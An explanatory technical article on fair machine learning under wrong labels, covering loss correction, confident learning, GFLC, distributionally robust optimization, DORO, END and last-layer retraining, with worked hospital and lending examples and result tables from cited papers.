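Under demographic parity, the bank must either lend less to A or more to B. When A is ten times as large as B, giving up loans in A costs the bank more than making bad loans in B, so it lends to 200 people in B who have only a 50% chance of repaying. When A is five times as large, the bank cuts its lending in A instead, and B benefits. The bank satisfies demographic parity exactly in both cases.

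Liu and colleagues found that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise, lower or preserve the group's average score, depending on the score distributions and the group sizes. Equal opportunity avoids harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it, but in others it does worse. It can even give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than maximizing profit would. Maximizing profit cannot lower the group's average as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs for the loan to raise their expected score, as in this example. Experiments with US credit scores from 2003 agreed with these predictions, though the researchers had to assume how scores respond to loans.

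Wrong records strengthen the case for a constraint. If the bank underestimates how likely people in B are to repay, it lends them too little, and extra loans are more likely to go to people who can repay. Deciding whether a constraint will help therefore requires knowing how accurate the scores are and how a loan affects the borrower.

With that knowledge, the bank could aim for the better outcome directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, the bank would make 200 loans in B whatever the size of A, if it accepted the small loss on the second hundred. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a training method that constrains the later effects of predictions instead of their error rates. The method needs data on how each person fared after an earlier model's decision,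 so a lender would have to track the people it turned away as well as its borrowers.

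## Which training methods cope with wrong labels?

Several training methods are meant to compensate for wrong labels, such as those in a bank's credit-scoring data. These methods can work well when the errors follow a simple pattern and the developer knows how common they are. In most of the experiments, both conditions held because the researchers created the errors themselves.

### Correcting the loss

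A developer who knows the noise rates can change the loss function so that the errors cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from the result they want. Let $L(+)$ and $L(-)$ be the ordinary penalties for a prediction when the true label is positive or negative. Let $\rho_+$ be the probability that a true positive gets a negative record, and $\rho_-$ the probability that a true negative gets a positive one. The corrected penalties $\tilde L(+)$ and $\tilde L(-)$, which apply to the recorded labels, should equal the ordinary penalty for the true label on average:

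$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde L(+) + \rho_+\,\tilde L(-) = L(+), \qquad (1-\rho_-)\,\tilde L(-) + \rho_-\,\tilde L(+) = L(-).$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\tilde L(+) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)L(+) - \rho_+L(-)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde L(-) = \frac{(1-\rho_+)L(-) - \rho_-L(+)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

Suppose a hospital records 30% of sick people as healthy and never records a healthy person as sick. A positive record then gets the penalty $(L(+) - 0.3L(-))/0.7$, and a negative record gets $L(-)$. Healthy people always have negative records, so their penalty is already right. A sick person has a positive record 70% of the time and a negative one 30% of the time, so their average penalty is

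$$0.7 \times \frac{L(+) - 0.3L(-)}{0.7} + 0.3\,L(-) = L(+).$$

For example, if the model gives a sick patient an 80% probability of being sick, the usual logarithmic loss is 0.22 if the patient is recorded as positive and 1.61 if recorded as negative. The corrected loss for a positive record is −0.37, which offsets the loss of 1.61 that the same patient would add if recorded as negative.

Weighting the records can produce the same classification. A patient with a 50% risk has only a 35% chance of a positive record, so the model should mark people as sick when their chance of a positive record is above 35%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the right weights move the threshold to this point. In this example, mistakes on positive records should have a weight of 0.65 and mistakes on negative records a weight of 0.35.

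With enough data, a model trained on the corrected loss approaches the best possible accuracy on the true labels. But the correction becomes unstable at high noise rates because it divides by $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$, where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the rates at which positive and negative labels are flipped. If both rates are 40%, it divides by 0.2, and chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect. When Natarajan and colleagues flipped 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones in a heart disease dataset of 270 people, the corrected loss still gave 84.4% accuracy. With 40% of both flipped, it gave 57.0%, barely better than predicting that everyone is healthy.

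### A separate correction for each group

If the noise rates differ between groups, each group needs its own correction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, the source of the earlier counterexamples, applies the formula with separate noise rates for each group. If the hospital misses 30% of the sick people in group B and none in A, only B's positive records get the changed penalty. The paper also corrects the fairness constraint by replacing each group's measured rates with estimates of the true ones.

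A second version, called group peer loss, needs only the sum of the two noise rates in each group. It takes the penalty for each record and subtracts the penalty calculated by comparing one random person's prediction with another random person's label. A model therefore gains little from agreeing with the labels by chance.

The researchers flipped between 10% and 55% of training labels, at rates that differed by group and class, and left the test labels alone. All the models had to satisfy equalized odds. In the table, the first number is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, in percentage points, and the second is the accuracy in percent.

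| Data | Original labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Corrected loss, true rates | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.5 / 83.8 | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.5 / 81.2 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| Re-arrest, four groups | 5.9 / 66.0 | 12.9 / 53.7 | 0.9 / 65.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
| German credit | 0.7 / 74.5 | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.8 / 68.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 1.6 / 70.5 |

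The corrections narrowed the gaps on the first two datasets, but using estimated rates lowered accuracy by several points. On the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, the corrected loss made the gap four times as wide. Peer loss with the true rates left no gap on these data and had an accuracy of 70.0%, but 70% of the people in the dataset have the same label, so the model probably made the same prediction for everyone.

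Milder noise was harder to correct. When the researchers flipped 10% of the women's labels in the census data, the corrected loss widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.2 points, while peer loss narrowed it to 1.4.

The corrected constraint is also flawed. It estimates the true TPR as $(1-\rho_+)$ times the measured TPR plus $\rho_+$ times the measured FPR. This makes the same strong assumption as the paper's proofs, that the prediction gives no further information about the true label once the recorded label is known. In the earlier missed-diagnosis example, doctors recorded 40% of B's sick people as healthy, and B's measured TPR of 0.80 was correct. The formula would change it to $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.54$, creating a 26-point gap between two groups that the model treats equally. The experiments always combine the corrected constraint with the corrected loss, so they do not show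 whether the constraint helped.

### Confident learning

The estimated rates in the table come from confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels without any trusted ones (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller later used it to find the errors in ImageNet and other test sets. The method compares labels with a model's predictions, as in this example of ten patients.

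| Patients | Recorded as | Predicted probability of being sick | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | sick | 90%, 80%, 70% | sick |
| 4 | sick | 20% | healthy |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | healthy | 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% | healthy |
| 9 | healthy | 40% | neither |
| 10 | healthy | 80% | sick |

1. **Predict.** The developer trains the model on part of the data and predicts the rest, then rotates the parts, so that no prediction comes from a model that saw that patient's label.
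2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The four patients recorded as sick have an average predicted probability of sickness of 65%. The six recorded as healthy have an average predicted probability of health of 70%.
3. **Count.** A patient counts as sick if their probability of sickness is at least 65%, and as healthy if their probability of health is at least 70%. Patient 9 reaches neither threshold.
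4. **Estimate the noise rates.** One of the five counted patients with healthy records looks sick, which scales up to 1.2 of all six. That makes $3 + 1.2 = 4.2$ truly sick patients, 29% of them with wrong records. By the same method, 17% of the truly healthy patients have wrong records.
5. **Remove and retrain.** The developer drops patients 4 and 10 and gives the others more weight to compensate. Each remaining sick patient counts $4.2/3 = 1.4$ times.

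Separate thresholds for each class prevent a model that is overconfident about one class from assigning too many records to it. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class and the model's probabilities are accurate enough.

In practice, confident learning also removes many correct labels. In a test with 20% of the labels changed in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the method found 86% of the errors, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. People who checked 500 flagged ImageNet photographs found a real problem in 58%, including photographs that fitted more than one category. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 differ from those people recognise.

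The method removed about 246,000 of a million Amazon reviews, although the estimated share of wrong labels was under 4%. Accuracy on held-out reviews still rose from 84.4% to 90.1%. The flagged reviews included sarcastic ones, such as a one-star review reading "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The label was probably right, and the simple text model had classified the review by the literal meaning of its words.

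Confident learning can also flag patients whose labels are correct. In the worked example, a model whose only input is whether symptoms are strong gives 240 people a 67% risk and the other 760 a 5% risk. Even if every label is correct, confident learning would flag the 80 healthy people with strong symptoms and the 40 sick people without them. It would estimate that the hospital had recorded a third of its sick people as healthy, even though the hospital had made no mistakes. Removing the flagged people would leave no sick patients with weak symptoms in the training data.

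### Robust losses and low-loss records

Robust losses leave the labels alone and limit how much any record can influence the model. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels that the model finds very unlikely can dominate training. A simple robust alternative is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, which is never more than 1. If this penalty is $a$ for the true label, it is $1-a$ for the wrong one. With random noise at rate $r$, the average penalty is therefore

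$$(1-r)\,a + r\,(1-a) = r + (1-2r)\,a,$$

so as long as $r$ is below one half, the prediction with the lowest penalty on the true labels also has the lowest on the recorded ones.

This argument fails for biased noise. If the hospital misses 30% of the sick people in group B and none elsewhere, a model trained with the robust loss still flags people in B only when their true risk exceeds 71%, the same distorted threshold that ordinary training produces.

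Other methods select or reweight records by their loss. Neural networks usually learn common patterns before they memorize unusual records, so a record with a high loss early in training is more likely to have a wrong label. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each picks low-loss records for the other to learn from. MentorNet starts with easier records to avoid learning from mislabeled ones. Northcutt and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels changed. In the second column of results, the errors occurred between only some pairs of classes, as when people confuse cats with dogs but not with ships.

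| Method | Accuracy, errors between all pairs of classes | Accuracy, errors between 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Co-Teaching | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| MentorNet | 64.4% | 61.5% |
| Robust loss (SCE) | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Confident learning | 86.7% | 86.9% |

The robust loss lost nearly all its advantage when the label errors followed more of a pattern. These photographs don't show groups of people, so the results don't measure fairness.

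Training only on low-loss records can harm a minority whose labels are correct. Suppose a dataset has 900 records from group A, 90 of them mislabeled, and 100 from group B, all labeled correctly. The model has learned mostly from A, and 40 people in B don't fit the pattern it learned, so their losses are as high as those of the 90 mislabeled records. If a method discards 90 of these 130 high-loss records, it will on average remove 62 mislabeled records from A and 28 correct ones from B. Group B would lose over a quarter of its records, all from people the model already predicts badly, and the next version would have even fewer examples of them to learn from.

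### Changing labels to make groups equal

Some recent methods deal with fairness and wrong labels together. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) links each record to the ten most similar ones and gives it a score to decide which labels to change. The score is higher if the neighbours have a different label, if the model is unsure about the record, or if changing the label would bring the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. *GFLC* then flips labels, starting with the highest scores, until each group's share of positive labels is within 5% of the overall share.

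Changing labels to bring the groups' rates together makes sense only if the true rates are equal. In the earlier prevalence shift example, 20% of group A and 40% of group B were sick. The overall rate is 30%, so the program would aim for 28.5% to 31.5% in both groups, changing 85 correct labels in A to "sick" and 85 in B to "healthy". Sulaiman and Roy also note that records from underrepresented groups tend to get higher scores, because more of their neighbours belong to the majority.

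Their experiment was designed to avoid the problem. They used a dataset of one million bank account applications, about 1.15% of them fraudulent, and shuffled the age column so that age had no relation to fraud. They then flipped labels only among applicants aged 50 or over. Because fraud is so rare, flipping 5% of these labels would mean that about four in five of the applicants labelled fraudulent in that group were labelled wrongly.

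With 5% of the labels flipped, a model trained on labels corrected by GFLC had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.813 for Fair-OBNC, an earlier method. With 20% flipped, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.752. GFLC also kept the groups' positive prediction rates nearly equal at every threshold. However, Sulaiman and Roy ran GFLC with one chosen configuration and averaged Fair-OBNC over 50 random ones, some of which were probably poor. They report no results for a model trained without any correction.

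### Outlines drawn differently for each group

In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour, and the labels are outlines people have drawn. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when annotators draw one group's outlines too small or too large. In 30,000 photographs of faces, the researchers left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank some or all of the women's.

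Measuring the model against the biased outlines understated the gap in overlap between men and women. With three quarters of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap was 10.0 points against the biased outlines and 17.0 against the correct ones. The researchers then applied confident learning to individual pixels. The estimated error rate stayed at about 3% for men but rose for women from 3.1% with no outlines shrunk to 15.0% with half of them shrunk. The method also detected that the outlines were too small, but this signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the error.

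To correct the bias, one method gives the network each person's group during training, so that it can learn how each group's outlines were drawn. One version also ignores the edges of outlines in the biased group. In use, the network treats everyone as a member of the group with the better outlines. The table shows the average overlap with the correct outlines and the gap in points between men and women.

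| Training method | Half of women's outlines shrunk | All of women's outlines shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% / 5.5 | 82.5% / 21.0 |
| Robust loss (GCE) | 92.3% / 6.6 | 82.5% / 21.3 |
| Group style, better group known | 96.8% / 0.5 | 89.0% / 8.9 |
| Group style, better group guessed | 93.7% / 4.2 | 85.3% / 16.1 |

The last version treats the group with the lower loss early in training as the one with the better outlines. This was correct in these experiments, but Parikh and colleagues warn that a low loss may only mean that a group's images are easier. If every group's outlines are biased, the method will reproduce the bias of the group it chooses.

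### Would a few different labels change the decision?

An organisation may not know which labels are wrong, but it can check whether a decision depends on just a few labels. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, start with one person's prediction and look for a small set of training labels whose reversal would change it. They rank training records in two ways. One uses linear regression as a rough stand-in for the neural network, because it has an exact formula for each label's contribution to a prediction. The other finds records that activate the same parts of the network as that person's record. They then flip the highest-ranked labels, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes.

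They tested over 1,100 people from seven datasets on topics such as credit, income and re-arrest. On the four larger datasets, they allowed changes to at most 0.1% of the training labels.

| Dataset | People tested | Predictions reversed, this method | Predictions reversed, random choice of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 200 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank marketing | 200 | 24 | 9 |
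| Census income | 200 | 44 | 15 |

These are minimum figures, since the search does not try every combination. On the three smaller datasets, where Kim and colleagues could try every eligible label, changing just one label reversed 20% to 30% of the predictions. They offer this as an audit and do not try to correct the model. A reversal shows that a decision is fragile and that the labels involved are worth checking, but not that any of them is wrong.

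### Where the noise rates come from

Loss correction needs noise rates, which cannot be estimated from noisy data alone. Suppose 35% of the people in group B with certain symptoms have positive records. The records would look the same if 35% of them were sick and all the records were correct, or if 50% were sick and the hospital missed 30% of those.

An extra assumption can make it possible to work out how many labels are wrong. If some symptoms made the disease certain, and only 70% of people with those symptoms had positive records, the other 30% of their records would have to be wrong. Confident learning makes a similar assumption, and it overestimated the errors in the worked example because a third of the people with the strongest symptoms were healthy. The failure of such an assumption may also explain a result in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. When the researchers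 applied the corrected loss to the census data without adding any noise, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The estimated rates worked better in the main experiments, where the researchers had created the kind of errors the method assumes.

Natarajan and colleagues instead tried different rates and kept those that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels. In the hospital example, this would tend to select no correction, because the model that best predicts the records repeats their errors.

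A wrong estimate shifts the threshold for the group it applies to. Suppose the hospital marks people as sick above a 50% risk and corrects the loss for group B, whose healthy members it never records as sick.

| Sick people in B with negative records | Rate the hospital assumes | True risk above which the model marks people in B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% (no correction) | 71% |
| 30% | 20% | 57% |
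| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 43% |
| 0% | 30% | 35% |

A rough estimate of the label error rates is better than none if the errors are real, but correcting labels that were already right creates a new difference between the groups. Natarajan and colleagues found that accuracy mostly held up when they used error rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4. However, they measured only accuracy, and the threshold does not move if the rates for positives and negatives are off by the same amount in the same direction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* reports that the additional fairness violation grows in proportion to the error in the rates.

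None of these papers estimated noise rates from a trusted sample. A hospital could do so by retesting randomly chosen people in each group. If it retested 500 people in B and found 100 who were truly sick, it could estimate a 30% noise rate to within about nine percentage points, which would put the threshold for B between 44% and 56%. To estimate the rate to within five points, it would need to find about 320 sick people, which would take about 1,600 retests if 20% of the group is sick.

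A single error rate per group is not enough if doctors miss faint tumours more often than obvious ones. Sulaiman and Roy describe a method by Tjandra and Wiens for such cases. A clinician checks a small part of the data, and the model learns from it which kinds of patient tend to have wrong records. The model then uses that pattern to weight the other records.

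## Do methods that protect the worst-served group tolerate wrong labels?

Loss correction and confident learning do nothing for a small group that a model serves badly, because the group contributes little to the average loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is designed to protect such groups. Most versions give extra weight to records that have a high loss, as mislabelled records usually do.

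### Training on the worst case

Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss, DRO minimizes the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)).$$

If the set is too wide, it will include populations that nobody will ever meet, and the model will sacrifice accuracy to guard against them. In group DRO, the set contains only mixtures of known groups, and the worst of these consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective becomes

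$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)),$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$.

Sagawa and colleagues train the model in a loop. Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights.

1. Measure each group's average loss on a batch of records, say 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, then rescale the weights to add up to one. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, A's weight falls to 0.35 and B's rises to 0.65.
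3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses, then return to the first step.

If the losses stayed the same, B's weight would reach 0.77 in the next round. Once B's loss falls below A's, the weights move back towards A.

Group DRO did not work well at first with large neural networks. These networks can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no high-loss group to give more weight to. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. With group DRO, it rose to 88.3% when researchers stopped training before the network could fit the training data perfectly.

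The table gives their best results, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. "Equal group weights" means every group has the same total weight throughout training. For each sentence pair in MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither.

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
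| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

### Training without group records

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of DRO that doesn't need records of group membership, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group.

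A simpler method of the same kind minimizes the model's average loss on the 10% of records with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least 10% of the population can have a higher average loss than those records, so reducing the loss on them limits the average loss of every such group. Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother rule. They choose a threshold $\eta$ and minimize the average of $(\ell - \eta)^2$ over the records whose loss $\ell$ is above $\eta$. With a threshold of 0.5, a record with a loss of 0.4 has no effect, and one with a loss of 1.5 has five times the influence of one with a loss of 0.7.

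They tested the method on autocomplete by training models on tweets with different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English, drawn from a set of 366,361. They paid 1,000 people to retype tweets using the suggestions, then used the answers to simulate what would happen if dissatisfied users left and the company retrained on those who stayed. Median satisfaction in the minority group was 4.0 out of 5 with DRO and 3.7 with ordinary training. The share willing to continue was 85% with DRO and 70% with ordinary training. Satisfaction among users of Standard American English fell slightly with DRO.

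Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss records may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. A 10% group with a low average loss could still contain many people the model serves badly, and the method might concentrate on them.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features found by the earlier layers into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ordinary network on the waterbird images after replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, up from 73.8% on the original images. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

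One remedy is to train the network normally, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group records for training. It trains one model, then a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

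| Data | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer matched group DRO on most of these datasets, with a small fraction of the computation and group records for only a small part of the data. However, when Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), they found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to misleading patterns.

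The best worst-group results in these comparisons are only a point or two above the original ones for group DRO. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) reports lower figures for group DRO and last-layer retraining, respectively 73.8% and 75.2% on Waterbirds and 81.4% and 83.1% on CelebA. The paper does not explain why these are so far below the original results, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods work today.

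### Why wrong labels attract weight

In the previous section's example, the 130 records with high losses were 90 mislabelled records from group A and 40 correctly labelled ones from group B. Methods for wrong labels discard such records, whereas JTT would repeat them, and about 69% of the extra copies would have wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues recognised this conflict and left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to noise.

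Knowing the groups does not solve the problem if one group has more wrong labels than the others. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, built a dataset with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, whose true labels all followed one simple rule. They flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group, then trained a linear model with group DRO. Group DRO ended up training the model only on the first group.

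Group DRO behaved this way because a group with wrong labels always has a high loss. If 20% of a group's labels are wrong at random, the best possible model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, and its average log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.22 for the same predictions in a group with correct labels. With a step size of 1, the noisy group's weight would be about 270 times that of each clean group after 20 rounds. The model would then learn almost entirely from the noisy group's 450 examples, 90 of them mislabelled, and largely ignore 550 correct ones from which it could have learned the same rule.

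The restrictions that make group DRO work, such as early stopping, probably make wrong labels a bigger problem. A network that can memorize its training data can reach near-zero loss even on wrong labels, but one whose training is stopped early cannot.

Piratla and colleagues propose Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which favours training on the group whose update would most reduce the average loss across all groups. Updates based on wrong labels help the other groups less, so the noisy group gets less weight. In the experiment, the worst group's loss on correctly labelled test data was 0.25 with CGD and 0.35 with group DRO. In a similar test with images of digits, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% with CGD and 85.9% with group DRO.

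CGD could neglect a small group that needs a different rule. If a disease has different symptoms in women and men, and most patients are men, updates that help women may barely improve the average. In another of the paper's experiments, two groups had 499 examples each and a third had two, and each group had a slightly different rule. CGD trained mostly on the group whose rule lay between the other two and did better than group DRO, but no group's rule conflicted sharply with the others.

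### Dropping the highest losses first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that wrong labels also harm DRO that doesn't use group records. They trained models on 5,049 records from COMPAS, the re-arrest data used in earlier sections. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. When they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did slightly worse and DRO did much worse.

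The 1,000 removed records were not necessarily mislabelled. Ordinary training is only about 69% accurate on these data, so many of the records probably described people whose re-arrest was hard to predict.

DORO discards a small share of the highest losses before applying DRO to the rest. For example, if a batch contains 1,000 records, the developer discards 1%, and DRO concentrates on the worst 10% of the rest, the algorithm ignores the 10 records with the highest losses and trains on the next 99. It chooses again for every batch, so a record it ignores once may count later. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

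| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO beat DRO on all three datasets, though by less than a point on COMPAS. The researchers did not add errors to the data for this comparison, so the number of wrong labels is unknown.

The method can discard records from the group it should protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could remove the whole group. In one experiment on this dataset, worst-group accuracy peaked when the researchers discarded 0.5% of records and fell when they discarded more. They chose such settings using a validation set that recorded group membership, and none of the ways they tried to choose a model without that information worked well.

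Zhai and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ the share of outliers (records that don't fit the true distribution, such as mislabelled ones), and $\sigma$ a limit on the root-mean-square loss over the clean data. The worst group's loss is then at most three times the loss that DORO minimizes or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

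whichever is larger. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this expression is about $3.0\sigma$. But no group of that size can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about $3.2\sigma$, whatever the training method. The guarantee therefore adds almost nothing at these values, though it becomes useful when outliers are rarer.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its rule for discarding records can fail even at estimating a simple average from partly corrupted data.

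### Using uncertainty instead of loss

A mislabelled record and a record from a neglected group can both have a high loss, but the model may be confident about the first and unsure about the second. Suppose a photograph of a waterbird on water is wrongly labelled "landbird". If the model is almost certain that it shows a waterbird, with a probability of 97%, the loss is 3.5. For a correctly labelled waterbird on land, the background suggests a landbird, so the model might give "waterbird" a probability of 45%. The model is then very uncertain, though the loss is only 0.8.

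*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method called END. END trains one model to find uncertain examples, then trains a second model with extra copies of them. The first model uses a robust loss like the one in the previous section and a penalty for overconfidence. Without these, a network might memorize wrong labels or be confidently wrong about waterbirds on land, and its uncertainty would no longer identify the right examples.

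The table shows worst-group accuracy after the researchers flipped training labels at random. SSA uses a small set of group records to guess the groups of the other training examples.

| Data | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| | SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
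| | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| | SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

JTT became worse than guessing because the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones. If 20 of every 100 labels are wrong and the second model trains on each of those ten times, its training data contain 80 right labels and 200 wrong ones. END lost at most five points, but it was less accurate than SSA when the researchers added no noise.

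Oh and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model with random noise, that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole. So if 20% of all labels are wrong, up to 20% of the extra copies may still have wrong labels. The proof does not cover biased noise.

When developers know the group of only some people, wrong labels may also affect which groups the others are assumed to belong to. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, assign the remaining people to groups in the way that gives the highest worst-group loss, while keeping the groups at roughly their known sizes. This resembles Wang and colleagues' constraints for unreliable group records. The method tends to place high-loss records in small groups with high weights, so much of the extra weight meant for a minority could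 go to mislabelled people from the majority.

### A guarantee for a single neuron

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that allows for both group shifts and labels that are wrong in any way. It covers a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function $\sigma$. One common choice of $\sigma$ replaces negative totals with zero.

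Let $w_*$ be the weights of the best neuron, the one with the lowest worst-case squared loss, and let OPT be its loss in the group where it does worst. Let $\lambda^*$ be the mixture of groups that is worst for this neuron. The algorithm finds weights $\hat w$ for which

$$\sum_g \lambda^*_g \, \mathbb{E}_{g}\big(\sigma(\hat w \cdot x) - y\big)^2 \le C \cdot \text{OPT} + \epsilon.$$

The paper calls this "constant-factor competitive" because $C$ is a fixed number that does not grow with the number of features or groups. If OPT were 0.01 and $C$ were 5, the loss would be at most 0.05, plus an error $\epsilon$ that more data and computation can reduce. The theorem states only that $C$ is above 1. Earlier results show that no efficient algorithm can achieve $C = 1$ in this setting, even for a single group.

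The algorithm requires each record's group membership as input. Within every group, extreme feature values must be rare, and the features must vary in every direction even among the records that activate the neuron most strongly.

The guarantee compares the algorithm with the best fit to the recorded labels. If a hospital records many sick people in group B as healthy, the best neuron will repeat the error, and so may the algorithm. The guarantee also weakens quickly as noise increases. If the labels are 0 and 1, and 20% of one group's labels are wrong at random, OPT is at least 0.16. With $C = 5$, the limit on the loss would then be at least 0.80, whereas predicting one half for everyone gives a loss of 0.25.

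### Plain reweighting and real errors

Weighting groups equally requires a record of each example's group, but the weights do not depend on the loss, so they cannot shift towards mislabelled examples during training. The table shows the share of total weight on mislabelled examples in Piratla and colleagues' dataset, and in a variant where the small group has the wrong labels instead.

| Training method | 20% wrong in a group of 450 | 20% wrong in the group of 100 |
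|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9% | 2% |
| Equal group weights | 7% | 7% |
| Group DRO, if it trains only on the noisy group | 20% | 20% |

Without added noise, equal weights do nearly as well as group DRO on photographs. In Piratla and colleagues' runs, a similar method that gave smaller groups more weight did better than group DRO on Waterbirds (86.9% against 85.0%) but worse on CelebA (84.3% against 86.1%). It did much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 76.6%), where ordinary training reached 69.0%. In four of five other comparisons, covering satellite images, poverty maps and tissue slides, group DRO did worse than ordinary training, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. None of these papers tested plain reweighting on data with noise in one group, so its advantage there is only a prediction from the arithmetic.

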